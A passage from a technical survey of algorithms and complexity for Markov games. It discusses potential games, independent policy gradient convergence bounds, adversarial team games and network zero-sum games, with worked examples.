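Shapley's method is efficient by the standard of the open problem, which allows running times polynomial in $1/(1-\gamma)$. But if the discount factor is part of the input, $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be exponential in the input length. For example, $\gamma=1-2^{-50}$ takes about 50 bits to write down, but the iteration bound for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is then more than $10^{15}$.

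No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for such inputs, even when the players take turns. In the turn-based case, deciding whether player 1's value is at least some number $c$ is in both NP and coNP, because the players have deterministic optimal policies that serve as easily checked proofs. To show that the value is at least $c$, one can present an optimal policy for player 1 and solve the decision process that player 2 then faces. An optimal policy for player 2 can similarly show that the value is less than $c$. In July 2026, Zwick (2026) still listed the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open problem in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm...*.

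For any fixed discount factor, known algorithms solve zero-sum turn-based games exactly, using a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In general-sum turn-based games with $\gamma=1/2$, by contrast, finding even a perfect 0.0005-equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

For discount factors very close to 1, the fastest known algorithm for turn-based games is Random-Action-Removal. It starts from any deterministic policy for one player, removes a random action that the policy does not use, and solves the smaller game recursively. If switching to the removed action would not improve the resulting policy, that policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the switch and repeats from the improved policy.

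Zwick proves that this takes an expected $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$ steps if the player controls $n$ states with $m\ge 2n$ actions in total. With two actions per state, the bound is $e^{2\sqrt n}$. For 100 states that is about $5\times10^8$ steps, whereas there are roughly $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

With simultaneous moves, an exact solution may be irrational even when all rewards and probabilities are rational. For example, the value of the burglar game is $(\sqrt{201}-3)/96$. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that deciding whether the value of a simultaneous-move game is at least a given number is as hard as SQRTSUM, the square-root problem described earlier.

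No known algorithm approximates the values of these games in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the number of bits in $\gamma$. Such an algorithm would also settle the open problem for turn-based games, which are a special case, because their values are fractions of limited length that one can recover from a sufficiently accurate approximation.

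## Games with an exact or approximate potential

Games in which players have a common interest are tractable because a single function, the potential, rises whenever one player improves its own value. Players who improve one at a time therefore cannot cycle. Simple gradient steps, which spiral outwards in matching pennies, increase the potential and reach an approximate equilibrium after polynomially many updates. Shapley's contraction argument does not carry over to these games, because even a game with identical rewards can have several equilibria with different values.

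### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ such that

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s)$$

for every player $i$, state $s$, stationary policies π and alternative policy $\pi_i'$. The function Φ is the potential. In an identical-interest game, where all players always receive the same reward, the common value is itself a potential.

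The players' rewards can also differ. At the crossing, a driver who switches from waiting to going gains 3/4 if the other driver waits and loses 1/2 if the other driver goes. Let Φ be 0 if both wait, 3/4 if exactly one goes and 1/4 if both go. When either driver switches, Φ then changes by exactly the amount that driver gains or loses.

The definition implies that the difference between $V_i$ and Φ does not change when player $i$ alone changes its policy. We can therefore write

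$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi}(s)+U_i(s,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $U_i$ depends only on the other players. At policies that maximise Φ from every state, no player can gain by deviating, so they form a perfect equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues use this to prove that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. Starting from a maximum of Φ, they replace one player's policy after another with a deterministic best response, which never lowers Φ. The token game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot be a Markov potential game.

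### Potentials in single states

Leonardos and colleagues show that a Markov game can lack a potential even when the immediate rewards in each state define a potential game. In their example, player A receives a reward in state 0 and player B receives one in state 1, whatever they do. The rewards within a state are constant, so each state is trivially a potential game. But each player also picks 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when the picks differ. In state 0, A wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ. The players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state, and no deterministic equilibrium exists.

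Obstacles can arise even without conflict over states. In the fishery, each boat's immediate reward depends only on its own action, and both boats want the stock to survive. Suppose the boats start by fishing gently and then make four changes, one boat at a time.

| Change | Gain to the boat that changes |
|---|---|
| Boat 1 switches to hard fishing | −1/6 |
| Boat 2 switches to tossing a fair coin | 1/48 |
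| Boat 1 returns to gentle fishing | 0 |
| Boat 2 returns to gentle fishing | 1/8 |

The boats are back to their original policies, so the changes in a potential would add up to zero. The gains add up to −1/48, so no potential exists. This is because a boat's policy affects how long the stock lasts, which rescales both boats' future rewards.

The fishery does have an ordinal potential, a function that rises exactly when the deviating player gains. If the boats fish hard with probabilities $x$ and $y$, one such function is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$. Leonardos and colleagues argue that gradient play still converges in games with a differentiable ordinal potential, but they don't give a convergence rate.

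A Markov game has an exact potential if all players have identical rewards. It also has one if every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions, in which case the discounted sum of the states' potentials is a potential for the whole game. Neither condition is necessary. Leonardos and colleagues construct a Markov potential game that contains a constant-sum state. One step after leaving that state, each player receives the other's reward from it, scaled up to cancel the discounting, so both end up with the same total.

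### Why independent policy gradient converges

If all players update at once, each following its own gradient as in the policy gradient method described earlier, the convergence proof has four steps.

1. **The players climb the same function.** Since $U_i$ does not depend on $\pi_i$, the gradient of $V_i$ with respect to $\pi_i$ is also the gradient of Φ. The projection acts on each player's policy separately. The independent updates therefore amount to one step of projected gradient ascent on Φ, although no player needs to know Φ.

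2. **The potential rises.** Leonardos and colleagues prove that when the policies move a distance $d$, the gradient of Φ changes by at most $\beta d$. With values normalised to lie between 0 and 1, $\beta=2n\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of players and $A$ the largest number of actions any of them has. If the step size is $1/\beta$, the gradient predicts a rise of at least $\beta$ times the squared length of the step, and curvature can cancel at most half of it. Hence
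$$\Phi(\pi^{t+1})-\Phi(\pi^t)\;\ge\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\pi^{t+1}-\pi^t\|^2.$$

3. **Some step is short.** If the highest and lowest values of Φ differ by $C$, the total rise is at most $C$. Among $T$ steps, at least one has a length of at most $\sqrt{2C/(\beta T)}$.

4. **A short step means a small gap.** If a large first-order improvement were available in some direction, the step would have been long. After a short step, the first-order improvement available to any player is therefore small, and by gradient domination so is its largest possible gain.

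The gap at the best iterate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so an ε-Nash equilibrium takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

The step size must be small because the players move simultaneously. If two drivers switch to their best responses at the same time, they can cycle like the boats in the fishery, even though either switch alone would have raised Φ. Small steps limit these interactions, and because β contains the factor $n$, more players require smaller steps.

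### Iteration and sample bounds

Leonardos and colleagues give the bound explicitly. In their units, where values are sums without the factor $1-\gamma$, the number of updates is

$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma\,D^2\,|S|\,A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is a distribution-mismatch coefficient, explained below, and $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, independently obtained a similar bound that grows with the sum $|A_1|+\dots+|A_n|$. For ten players with five actions each, the sum is 50, whereas a central learner that chooses joint actions has almost 10 million of them to consider.

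In the ordinary policy gradient, the entry for state $s$ and action $a_i$ is the action's value multiplied by how often play visits $s$, so learning is slow in rarely visited states. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, drop the visit frequency and use the action values alone. The updates no longer follow the gradient of Φ, so proving that Φ rises requires a different argument, based on the exact formula for the gain from changing a policy.

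| | Updates with exact gradients | Samples | What is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Gap of the best iterate |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $n/\varepsilon^6$ | Average squared gap |
| Ding and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | Average gap |

The sample bounds apply to players who see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. In Zhang, Ren and Li's algorithm, the players hold their policies fixed for on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps while each player estimates the decision process it faces. Each player then computes a gradient from its estimates. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ such rounds, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ steps. Leonardos and colleagues instead estimate gradients with REINFORCE. Ding and colleagues' sample bound also covers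 games with infinitely many states if each player's action values are linear in a known set of features.

The constants in these bounds matter too. An example is a game with 10 states, $\gamma=0.9$, a uniformly random starting state, and two players who share a reward and have 5 actions each. The bound of Leonardos and colleagues can require about $10^{13}$ updates to guarantee a gap of 0.01 in normalised units. Ding and colleagues prove a better bound for identical rewards, which gives about $10^8$ updates here, ignoring a constant factor.

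In practice, learning rates larger than the theory allows can work. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations, with a learning rate about 6,000 times the theorem's limit. Agents earn more when more of them share a location, but if more than four do, everyone's rewards drop until the agents spread out with two in each location. In all ten runs, the agents learned to avoid this drop by placing four at each of the two best locations.

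### Distribution mismatch

Because the gradient is small in rarely visited states, it can greatly understate what a player could gain there. The coefficient $D$ bounds this effect:

$$D=\max_{\pi,\,s}\;\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that play spends in $s$ when it starts from μ. Zhang, Ren and Li use a related coefficient $M$, the largest ratio between the shares of time that any two policies spend in the same state.

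The mismatch does not prevent efficient computation, because a program that has the reward and transition tables can compute gradients as if play started in a uniformly random state, which makes $D$ at most $|S|$. The range of Φ is also at most $n$ in normalised units, since changing one player's policy at a time can turn any joint policy into any other. Markov potential games therefore meet the standard of the open problem.

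Learners who cannot choose where play starts may be much worse off. For example, suppose two players in a corridor of 20 rooms advance only if both press forward, and otherwise return to the entrance. If each player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press forward, they spend about a trillionth as much time in the last room as they would if they always pressed forward, so $M$ is at least $10^{12}$. The number of updates in Zhang, Ren and Li's bound grows with $M^2$ and the number of samples with $M^6$. Their theorem does not apply if some policy never visits some state.

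Ding and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a minimax coefficient, which replaces μ in the denominator with the distribution that minimizes the largest ratio. This coefficient is at most $|S|$, because no ratio exceeds $|S|$ when that distribution is uniform. But using it raises their bound for general potential games from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates. They get a $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound with the minimax coefficient only when all players have identical rewards. Their sample bounds still contain the ordinary coefficient.

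### Poor equilibria

None of these theorems guarantees a good equilibrium. Suppose ten firms each choose whether to adopt a new standard or keep the old one. If all ten adopt it, each receives 1. Otherwise, each receives 0.01 for every firm that keeps the old standard. If the firms start by tossing fair coins, the other nine all adopt with probability only 1/512, so a firm raises the expected common reward by keeping the old standard. Every firm's gradient therefore favors the old standard, and the firms end up with a reward of 0.1 instead of 1. This happens even though their interests are identical, and a central learner that controlled all ten would find the best outcome.

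Zhang, Ren and Li show that a strict equilibrium, to which nearby play converges in any game, is a strict local maximum of Φ in a potential game. An equilibrium in which every player gives every action positive probability is a saddle point, and Φ increases in some direction away from it. At the crossing, two drivers who start with the same policy and follow exact gradients keep identical policies and approach the equilibrium where each goes with probability 3/5 and gets 2/5. But any small difference between their policies grows until one driver always goes and the other always waits.

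Leonardos and colleagues leave open how bad the worst equilibrium of a Markov potential game can be compared with the best joint policy.

### Learning without knowing the type of game

A player that sees only its own rewards cannot tell whether it is in a potential game or a zero-sum game, and plain gradient steps fail in zero-sum games. Ding and colleagues show that the optimistic gradient method of Wei and colleagues, which changes its value estimates slowly, works in both. In two-player games with identical rewards, the policies' gap converges to zero. A single choice of step sizes gives an average gap of order $T^{-1/6}$ over $T$ rounds in both zero-sum and identical-reward games, so halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

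Fictitious play also converges in both kinds of game under some conditions. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, study a version of the method described earlier for zero-sum games. In this version, the players know the transition probabilities and update their estimates for every state at every step.

The identical-interest case needs a new proof. In a fixed stage game with a common payoff, players who move gradually towards their best responses raise that payoff, so the value estimates tend to rise too. The estimates can still fall from one step to the next, but Sayin and colleagues show that the accumulated falls become negligible. Since the estimates are also bounded, they converge.

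A second difficulty is that each player keeps its own value estimates, so the stage games defined by those estimates may stop having a common payoff. Having a single controller helps because only player 1's actions affect the next state, so players who disagree about the value of future states disagree only about a term that depends on player 1's action. The other players cannot influence that term, so their incentives are the same as if they shared player 1's estimates. The action values always converge. The players' estimates of one another's policies converge to an equilibrium if the limiting stage games have at most countably many equilibria. The result gives no convergence rate, and fictitious play can be exponentially slow even in one-shot games.

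Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, remove the single controller and the need to see other players' actions. A player observes the state and its own rewards, and updates three things at different speeds:

- The fast critic estimates the value of each of the player's own actions from the latest reward and the value of the next state.
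- The actor moves the policy part of the way towards the action that the fast critic rates highest, while keeping a fixed exploration probability $e$.
- The slow critic moves its estimate of each state's value towards the average of the fast critic's action values under the current policy.

For example, the three step sizes after $k$ steps could be $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.95}$ and $k^{-1}$. At step 10,000 they are about 0.004, 0.00016 and 0.0001.

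The actor is designed to move towards the best action rather than towards a smoothed response like the one used in the Q-learning method for zero-sum games. Apart from the effect of the fixed exploration, such a move never lowers the payoff that the fast critic predicts. The proof for identical-interest games uses this property, which smoothed responses do not always have, to show that values tend to rise.

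With probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any number greater than $2e/(1-\gamma)$, in normalised units with rewards between −1 and 1. For $e=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this threshold is 0.02. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and identical-interest games with any number of players. It gives no convergence rate, and it requires every state to have a positive probability of following every other state in a single step, whatever the players do. This excludes even simple environments such as a corridor that takes several steps to cross.

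### Weakly acyclic games

The two boats stop cycling if only one of them switches at a time. When one fishes hard and the other gently, they reach an equilibrium as soon as one switches to its best response. A game is weakly acyclic if, whatever deterministic stationary policies the players start with, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game is weakly acyclic, because each switch raises the potential Φ and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

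Arslan and Yüksel developed a decentralised Q-learning method for these games in 2017. As Sayin and colleagues describe it, the players keep their policies fixed during coordinated exploration phases, so each one faces an ordinary decision process and can learn the values of its actions. Between phases, players may switch to better deterministic policies. Play converges to a deterministic equilibrium. In 2021, Gao and colleagues bounded the number of samples this requires. The method cannot solve games without a deterministic equilibrium, such as the token game and many zero-sum games.

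### Approximate potentials

Few games have an exact potential, but many nearly do. Guo and colleagues introduced Markov α-potential games, in which the two sides of the definition may differ by up to α:

$$\Big|\big[V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\big]-\big[\Phi^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s)\big]\Big|\le\alpha.$$

Policies that maximise Φ from every state are an α-Nash equilibrium, since a deviation cannot raise Φ and so gains at most α.

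The fishery is close to a potential game in this sense. From a healthy stock, the function

$$\Phi(x,y)=\frac{2+x+y}{4(1+2x+2y)}+\frac{x}{4(1+2x)}+\frac{y}{4(1+2y)}$$

has a mismatch of less than 0.015. No function can do better than about 0.005, because the four changes in the table above leave a total discrepancy of 1/48.

Every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α. With normalised values and rewards between 0 and 1, a constant Φ gives $\alpha=1$, because no deviation changes a player's value by more than 1. The resulting guarantee is trivial, since any policies form a 1-equilibrium. In matching pennies, no choice of Φ gives a smaller α. The players can take turns switching sides, each gaining 1, and return to the start after four switches. Φ must also return to its starting value, so the gain from a switch differs from the change in Φ by at least 1 on average. An approximate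 potential therefore does not avoid the hardness results, and helps only in games where α is small.

A small α also doesn't guarantee similar gradients, because two functions can be close while their slopes differ greatly. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore replace α with $\kappa\,\|\pi_i'-\pi_i\|$, so that small changes of policy allow only small mismatches. They call the result a Markov near-potential function. Each player's gradient then differs from the potential's by at most about κ. Such a function exists for every finite game, and policies that maximise it form an equilibrium up to an error of $\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}$.

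Maheshwari and colleagues apply this to players who update their action values quickly and move their policies slowly towards a best response. They show that Φ rises whenever play is not at an approximate equilibrium, where the allowed error grows with κ, the amount of exploration, the mismatch coefficient and the square of the number of players. Play therefore ends up where Φ is at least as high as its lowest value among these approximate equilibria.

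That region can contain policies that are far from any equilibrium. At the crossing, κ is zero and the coin-tossing equilibrium has $\Phi=0.45$. If one driver always goes and the other goes half the time, Φ is 0.5, but the second driver could gain 1/4 by always waiting. In a sharper theorem, Maheshwari and colleagues show that play converges to the neighbourhood of a single equilibrium if the game has finitely many equilibria and Φ is Lipschitz continuous. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate.

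In September 2026, Etesami gave finite-time bounds for α-potential games in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*. If the players hold their policies fixed while collecting data, the average gap after time $T$ is, with high probability, of order $T^{-1/4}$ plus fixed error terms. If they instead update after every step, and only in the current state, the order is $T^{-2/15}$, again plus fixed error terms. Halving the shrinking part of the bound takes 16 times as long in the first case and about 180 times as long in the second.

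The fixed terms depend on α, any bias in the players' estimates, and how much one player's action can change the distribution of the next state. The bounds are therefore most informative when each player has little influence on the state, as in a congestion game with many users. They contain no mismatch coefficient, but Etesami rules out unreachable states by assuming that, as long as all players explore, play visits every state within a fixed number of steps with at least some minimum probability.

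### General utilities

The convergence argument extends to objectives that are not sums of rewards. Barakat and colleagues study general-utility Markov games, in which a player's utility can be any differentiable function that is jointly concave in the players' occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time each player spends on each pair of a state and its own action. For example, a player might want to imitate an expert, or a team might want to spread its visits evenly over the area it patrols. Bellman's equations do not apply to such objectives, but a form of gradient domination still holds, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the points where no player has a first-order improvement, provided that μ gives every state positive weight. If the utilities also have a potential, independent policy gradient finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with exact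 gradients. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples with a generative model and $1/\varepsilon^5$ from ordinary play. Joint concavity excludes even some simple utilities, such as the product of two players' shares of time.

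## Team-against-adversary and network zero-sum games

Some games that mix conflict and cooperation also have efficient algorithms for stationary equilibria. In one class, a team with a common reward faces a single adversary. In another, players interact in pairs on a network and all rewards add up to zero.

With more than two players, the zero-sum property alone does not make Nash equilibria easier to find. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. The original players' equilibria stay the same, so finding equilibria in three-player zero-sum games is at least as hard as in general two-player games. Team-against-adversary and network zero-sum games therefore both need more structure.

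### Adversarial team Markov games

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which $n$ team members always receive the same reward and a single adversary receives minus their total. Each team member has its own policy and randomises independently. These games include two-player zero-sum games, where the team has one member, and identical-interest games, where the adversary has only one action. The paper's results also hold if the team members' rewards differ but have a potential function.

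For example, suppose a burglar breaks into either a bank or a shop, and two guards each choose a building to watch. They catch the burglar only if both are at the right building. If the guards toss independent fair coins, they catch the burglar with probability 1/4 whatever the burglar does. If the burglar also tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain by deviating. In one equilibrium that is worse for the guards, both always watch the bank and the burglar always chooses the shop. They never catch the burglar, but neither guard can change that by switching buildings alone.

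A single player controlling both guards could send them together to a random building and succeed half the time. But the guards randomise independently, so von Neumann's minimax theorem does not hold here. They can guarantee a success probability of at most 1/4 if they commit to their policies first, but at least 1/2 if the burglar commits first. So we cannot solve the game by treating the team as one player, who would also have exponentially many actions.

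Finding the team's best guarantee is hard even in one-state games with three players. The algorithm below looks for any Nash equilibrium, which may be poor for the team.

### Gradient steps against a best response

Let $V(x,y)$ be the adversary's value when the team uses the policies $x$ and the adversary uses $y$, and let $\varphi(x)=\max_y V(x,y)$. The algorithm of Kalogiannis and colleagues, IPGMax, repeats two steps:

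1. The adversary computes a best response $y$ to the team's current policies.
2. Each team member takes a small gradient step to reduce $V(x,y)$, changing only its own policy, and projects the result back onto the set of policies.

Together, the team's steps amount to gradient descent on $\varphi$. This function has kinks where the adversary's best response changes, and the gradient need not shrink near a kink. Suppose the guards watch the bank with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The burglar chooses the bank if $p+q<1$ and the shop if $p+q>1$, and the guards shift towards whichever he chooses. They therefore keep crossing the line $p+q=1$, while $p$ and $q$ get closer together and both approach 1/2. If both guards start by always watching the bank, however, their gradients are zero and they stay there.

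Since the size of the gradient is not a useful measure of progress, the analysis uses a different one. Let $\tilde x$ be the policies that minimise

$$\varphi(x)+\ell\,\|x-\hat x\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is a bound on how quickly the gradient of $V$ changes. The team's policies $\hat x$ are nearly stationary if $\tilde x$ is close to $\hat x$. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that some iterate is within $\delta$ of its $\tilde x$ after on the order of $1/\delta^4$ rounds. A few iterates chosen at random will very probably include a suitable one.

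### The adversary's policy

The team's strategies and the adversary's latest best response usually do not form an equilibrium together. When both guards toss fair coins to choose a building, the two buildings are equally safe for the burglar, so the best-response step may return the strategy of always choosing the bank. A guard could then raise the guards' chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2 by always watching the bank. In equilibrium, the burglar must also toss a fair coin, so that the guards' incentives to move towards each building cancel out.

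To show that a suitable policy always exists, Kalogiannis and colleagues write the search for $\tilde x$ as an optimisation problem over the team's policies $x$ and a value $v(s)$ for each state. With the normalisation used here, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)+\ell\|x-\hat x\|^2$$

subject to

$$v(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\,r(s,x,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,x,b)\,v(s')$$

for every state $s$ and adversary action $b$, where $r$ is the adversary's reward. For fixed $x$, the smallest values that satisfy the constraints are the adversary's best-response values, so the solution is $\tilde x$.

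Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s,b)\ge0$, which measures how much the minimum would rise if we tightened the constraint slightly. The optimality conditions for $v$ are

$$\sum_b\lambda(s',b)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,b}\lambda(s,b)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde x,b).$$

The discounted numbers of visits to the states satisfy the same equations. We can therefore read $\lambda(s,b)$ as the discounted number of times that the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$, which gives the policy

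$$y(b\mid s)=\frac{\lambda(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\lambda(s,b')}.$$

A multiplier is positive only if its constraint holds with equality, so $y$ uses only optimal actions and is a best response to $\tilde x$. The optimality conditions for $x$ imply that no team member has a first-order improvement against $y$, apart from a small effect of the quadratic term, so by gradient domination none can gain much by deviating. Gradient domination holds for each team member separately but not for the whole team, which is why both guards can get stuck at the bank.

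Such multipliers may not exist in a non-convex problem. They exist here because we can loosen all the constraints at once by raising every $v(s)$ by the same amount. This raises the left side of each constraint by the full amount and the right side by only $\gamma$ times as much.

The algorithm has access to $\hat x$ but not $\tilde x$, so it solves a linear program based on $\hat x$, with slightly relaxed constraints, to find approximate multipliers and the adversary's policy. The argument requires a single adversary. With two, the multipliers would give probabilities for the adversaries' joint actions, which might be correlated.

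### Running time and learning

Let $D$ be the mismatch coefficient defined for potential games, but with discounted numbers of visits in place of shares of time. If the adversary has $B$ actions and values are sums without the factor $1-\gamma$, IPGMax runs for

$$T=\frac{512\,|S|^8D^4\left(\sum_k|A_k|+B\right)^4}{(1-\gamma)^{12}\,\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds. As with potential games, a uniformly random starting state keeps $D$ to at most $|S|/(1-\gamma)$, so these games meet the standard of the open problem. The bound is still enormous. For 10 states, three players with five actions each, $\gamma=0.9$, a uniform start and $\varepsilon=0.1$ (0.01 in normalised units), it exceeds $10^{35}$ rounds.

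Kalogiannis and colleagues point out that a running time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is unlikely even for one-state games, because these include potential games. Finding an equilibrium in a potential game is complete for CLS, a subclass of PPAD whose complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

The linear program requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas (2024), in *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, remove this requirement. Each player sees only the states and its own rewards, and the numbers of samples and updates are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $|S|$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the sum of the players' numbers of actions. The players take turns updating, so they need a little coordination.

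The 2024 method subtracts a small penalty, proportional to $\sum_{s,b}\lambda(s,b)^2$, from the adversary's value. For fixed team policies, the value is linear in $\lambda$, so the penalty gives the adversary a unique best response. When the guards toss fair coins, for example, the penalty makes the burglar do the same. This best response completes the equilibrium without a linear program. Team members cannot see the adversary's actions, so they cannot estimate the penalty's effect on their gradients, but the method provably tolerates the resulting errors.

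### Equilibrium collapse in one-state network games

In a polymatrix game, each link of a network joins two players who play a two-player game. A player chooses one action for all its links and receives the sum of its rewards from them:

$$u_i(a)=\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i}u_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

The game is zero-sum if the rewards of all players always add up to zero. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) gives the example of a fashion game, in which conformists want to match their neighbours and rebels want to differ from them. If every link joins a conformist and a rebel, exactly one of the two is satisfied, so the total reward is constant and subtracting a constant makes it zero.

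Yang Cai and three colleagues showed in 2016 that, in these games, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) yields a Nash equilibrium when each player independently uses its own action probabilities from the CCE. For any ε-CCE $\sigma$, let $x$ be these independent policies, and let $b_i$ be the highest payoff player $i$ can get by deviating from $\sigma$.

1. Each term of $u_i$ involves only one other player, so correlation between the others does not affect a deviating player. Player $i$ can therefore also get at most $b_i$ against $x$.
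2. Since $\sigma$ is an ε-CCE, $b_i\le u_i(\sigma)+\varepsilon$. The rewards $u_i(\sigma)$ add up to zero, so $\sum_i b_i\le n\varepsilon$.
3. The rewards $u_i(x)$ also add up to zero, so $\sum_i\big(b_i-u_i(x)\big)\le n\varepsilon$. No term in this sum is negative, so no player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$ by deviating from $x$.

An efficient algorithm for CCEs, such as averaging the play of suitable learning rules, therefore also finds Nash equilibria.

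The proof needs both assumptions, that the game is zero-sum and that each player's reward is a sum of pairwise terms. The two drivers at the crossing play a pairwise game that is not zero-sum, and the marginals of their CCE are not a Nash equilibrium. Adding a third player whose reward is the negative of the drivers' total makes the game zero-sum, but this reward depends jointly on both drivers' actions, so it is not a sum of terms that each involve the third player and one driver.

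### Control of the transitions

In a Markov game, a player's future rewards also depend on who influences the next state. Kalogiannis and Panageas prove collapse for zero-sum polymatrix Markov games in which a single player controls the transitions at each state, though the controller may differ between states. Correlation among the other players then affects neither a deviating player's immediate reward nor its transition probabilities. The deviating player therefore faces the same decision process against $\sigma$ as against $x$, and the three steps above work with values in place of rewards. The policies may be stationary or depend on the step number, but the result does not cover a CCE that depends on earlier play.

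Park and colleagues allow slightly more general transitions, in which the controller at each step is random, with probabilities that depend only on the state. In the fashion game, for instance, the trend could shift towards the choice of a randomly selected influencer. An influencer affects everyone's future, so Park and colleagues require the network to link each influencer to all the other players.

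Collapse can fail if two players jointly control a transition. In an example from Kalogiannis and Panageas, two players can each take 1/20 at each of two steps, but if both take it at the first step, each loses 1/2 at the second. A third player, who has no choices to make, pays their rewards. Suppose a signal tells exactly one of the two, chosen at random, to take the money at each step. Each then gets 1/20 on average, and neither can do better by ignoring the signal. If they toss separate coins instead, each averages $-13/160$. Either could get 0 by never taking the money, so the separate coin tosses are not a Nash equilibrium. The rewards are pairwise and add up to zero, so only the joint control of the transition prevents collapse. Another method might still solve such games efficiently, but Kalogiannis and Panageas leave that question open.

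With only two players, no restriction on the transitions is needed, because a deviating player faces a single opponent, who has no other player to correlate with.

### Time-dependent and stationary equilibria

Equilibrium collapse yields a stationary Nash equilibrium only if one can find a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Kalogiannis and Panageas use an existing algorithm that finds time-dependent CCEs, so the Nash equilibrium they compute in polynomial time is also time-dependent.

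Park and colleagues also compute time-dependent equilibria by working backwards from a distant last step. At every step, the players' future values add up to zero and the transitions keep the pairwise structure, so each stage game is a zero-sum polymatrix game, which is efficiently solvable. The fastest versions of their algorithm take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors.

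Stationary equilibria are much harder to find. Park and colleagues prove that, for some constant ε, finding a perfect stationary ε-CCE is PPAD-hard with $\gamma=1/2$ if the network contains a triangle or a path of four players. Because CCEs collapse to Nash equilibria in these games, finding a perfect stationary Nash equilibrium is equally hard. They also prove the same hardness for the gap averaged over μ, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which has since been proved.

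The triangle proof turns any two-player turn-based game into a network game by adding a bank. We can do this with the token game:

| Action | Payments |
|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | The bank pays 1 to player 1 |
| Player 1 sends | The bank pays 3 to player 1, who pays 3 to player 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | The bank pays 4 to player 2, who pays 3 to player 1 |
| Player 2 sends | None |

All rewards are the same as before. When player 1 sends, the bank cannot pay player 2 directly, because the payment between the bank and player 2 would then depend on player 1's action. The bank has no choices, so in the only stationary equilibrium the players still send with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12.

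The only connected networks without a triangle or a path of four players are stars, in which every link joins the centre to an outer player. With more than two players, only the centre can influence transitions, so the outer players maximise their immediate rewards. These sum to the negative of the centre's reward, so together the outer players act like one opponent who minimises the centre's reward. Shapley's operator is therefore a contraction for the centre's values, and value iteration finds a stationary equilibrium efficiently.

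Other networks lack this property. A player may be indifferent between two actions that benefit different neighbours, so a stage game can have equilibria with different payoffs, and value iteration may have no single fixed point.

Park and colleagues also prove that the players' estimates in fictitious play converge to a stationary equilibrium on star-shaped networks, under conditions like those for two-player zero-sum games. The theorem does not include a convergence rate.

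### The Minty condition

Gradient methods may also find stationary equilibria when one player controls all the transitions. Many convergence proofs for such methods rely on the Minty condition, which requires some fixed policies $x^*$ such that

$$\sum_i\nabla_iV_i(x)\cdot(x_i^*-x_i)\ge0\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to player $i$'s policy. In other words, if every player considers moving towards $x^*$, the gains that their gradients predict add up to at least zero. One-state zero-sum games with two players satisfy the condition, but some zero-sum Markov games do not.

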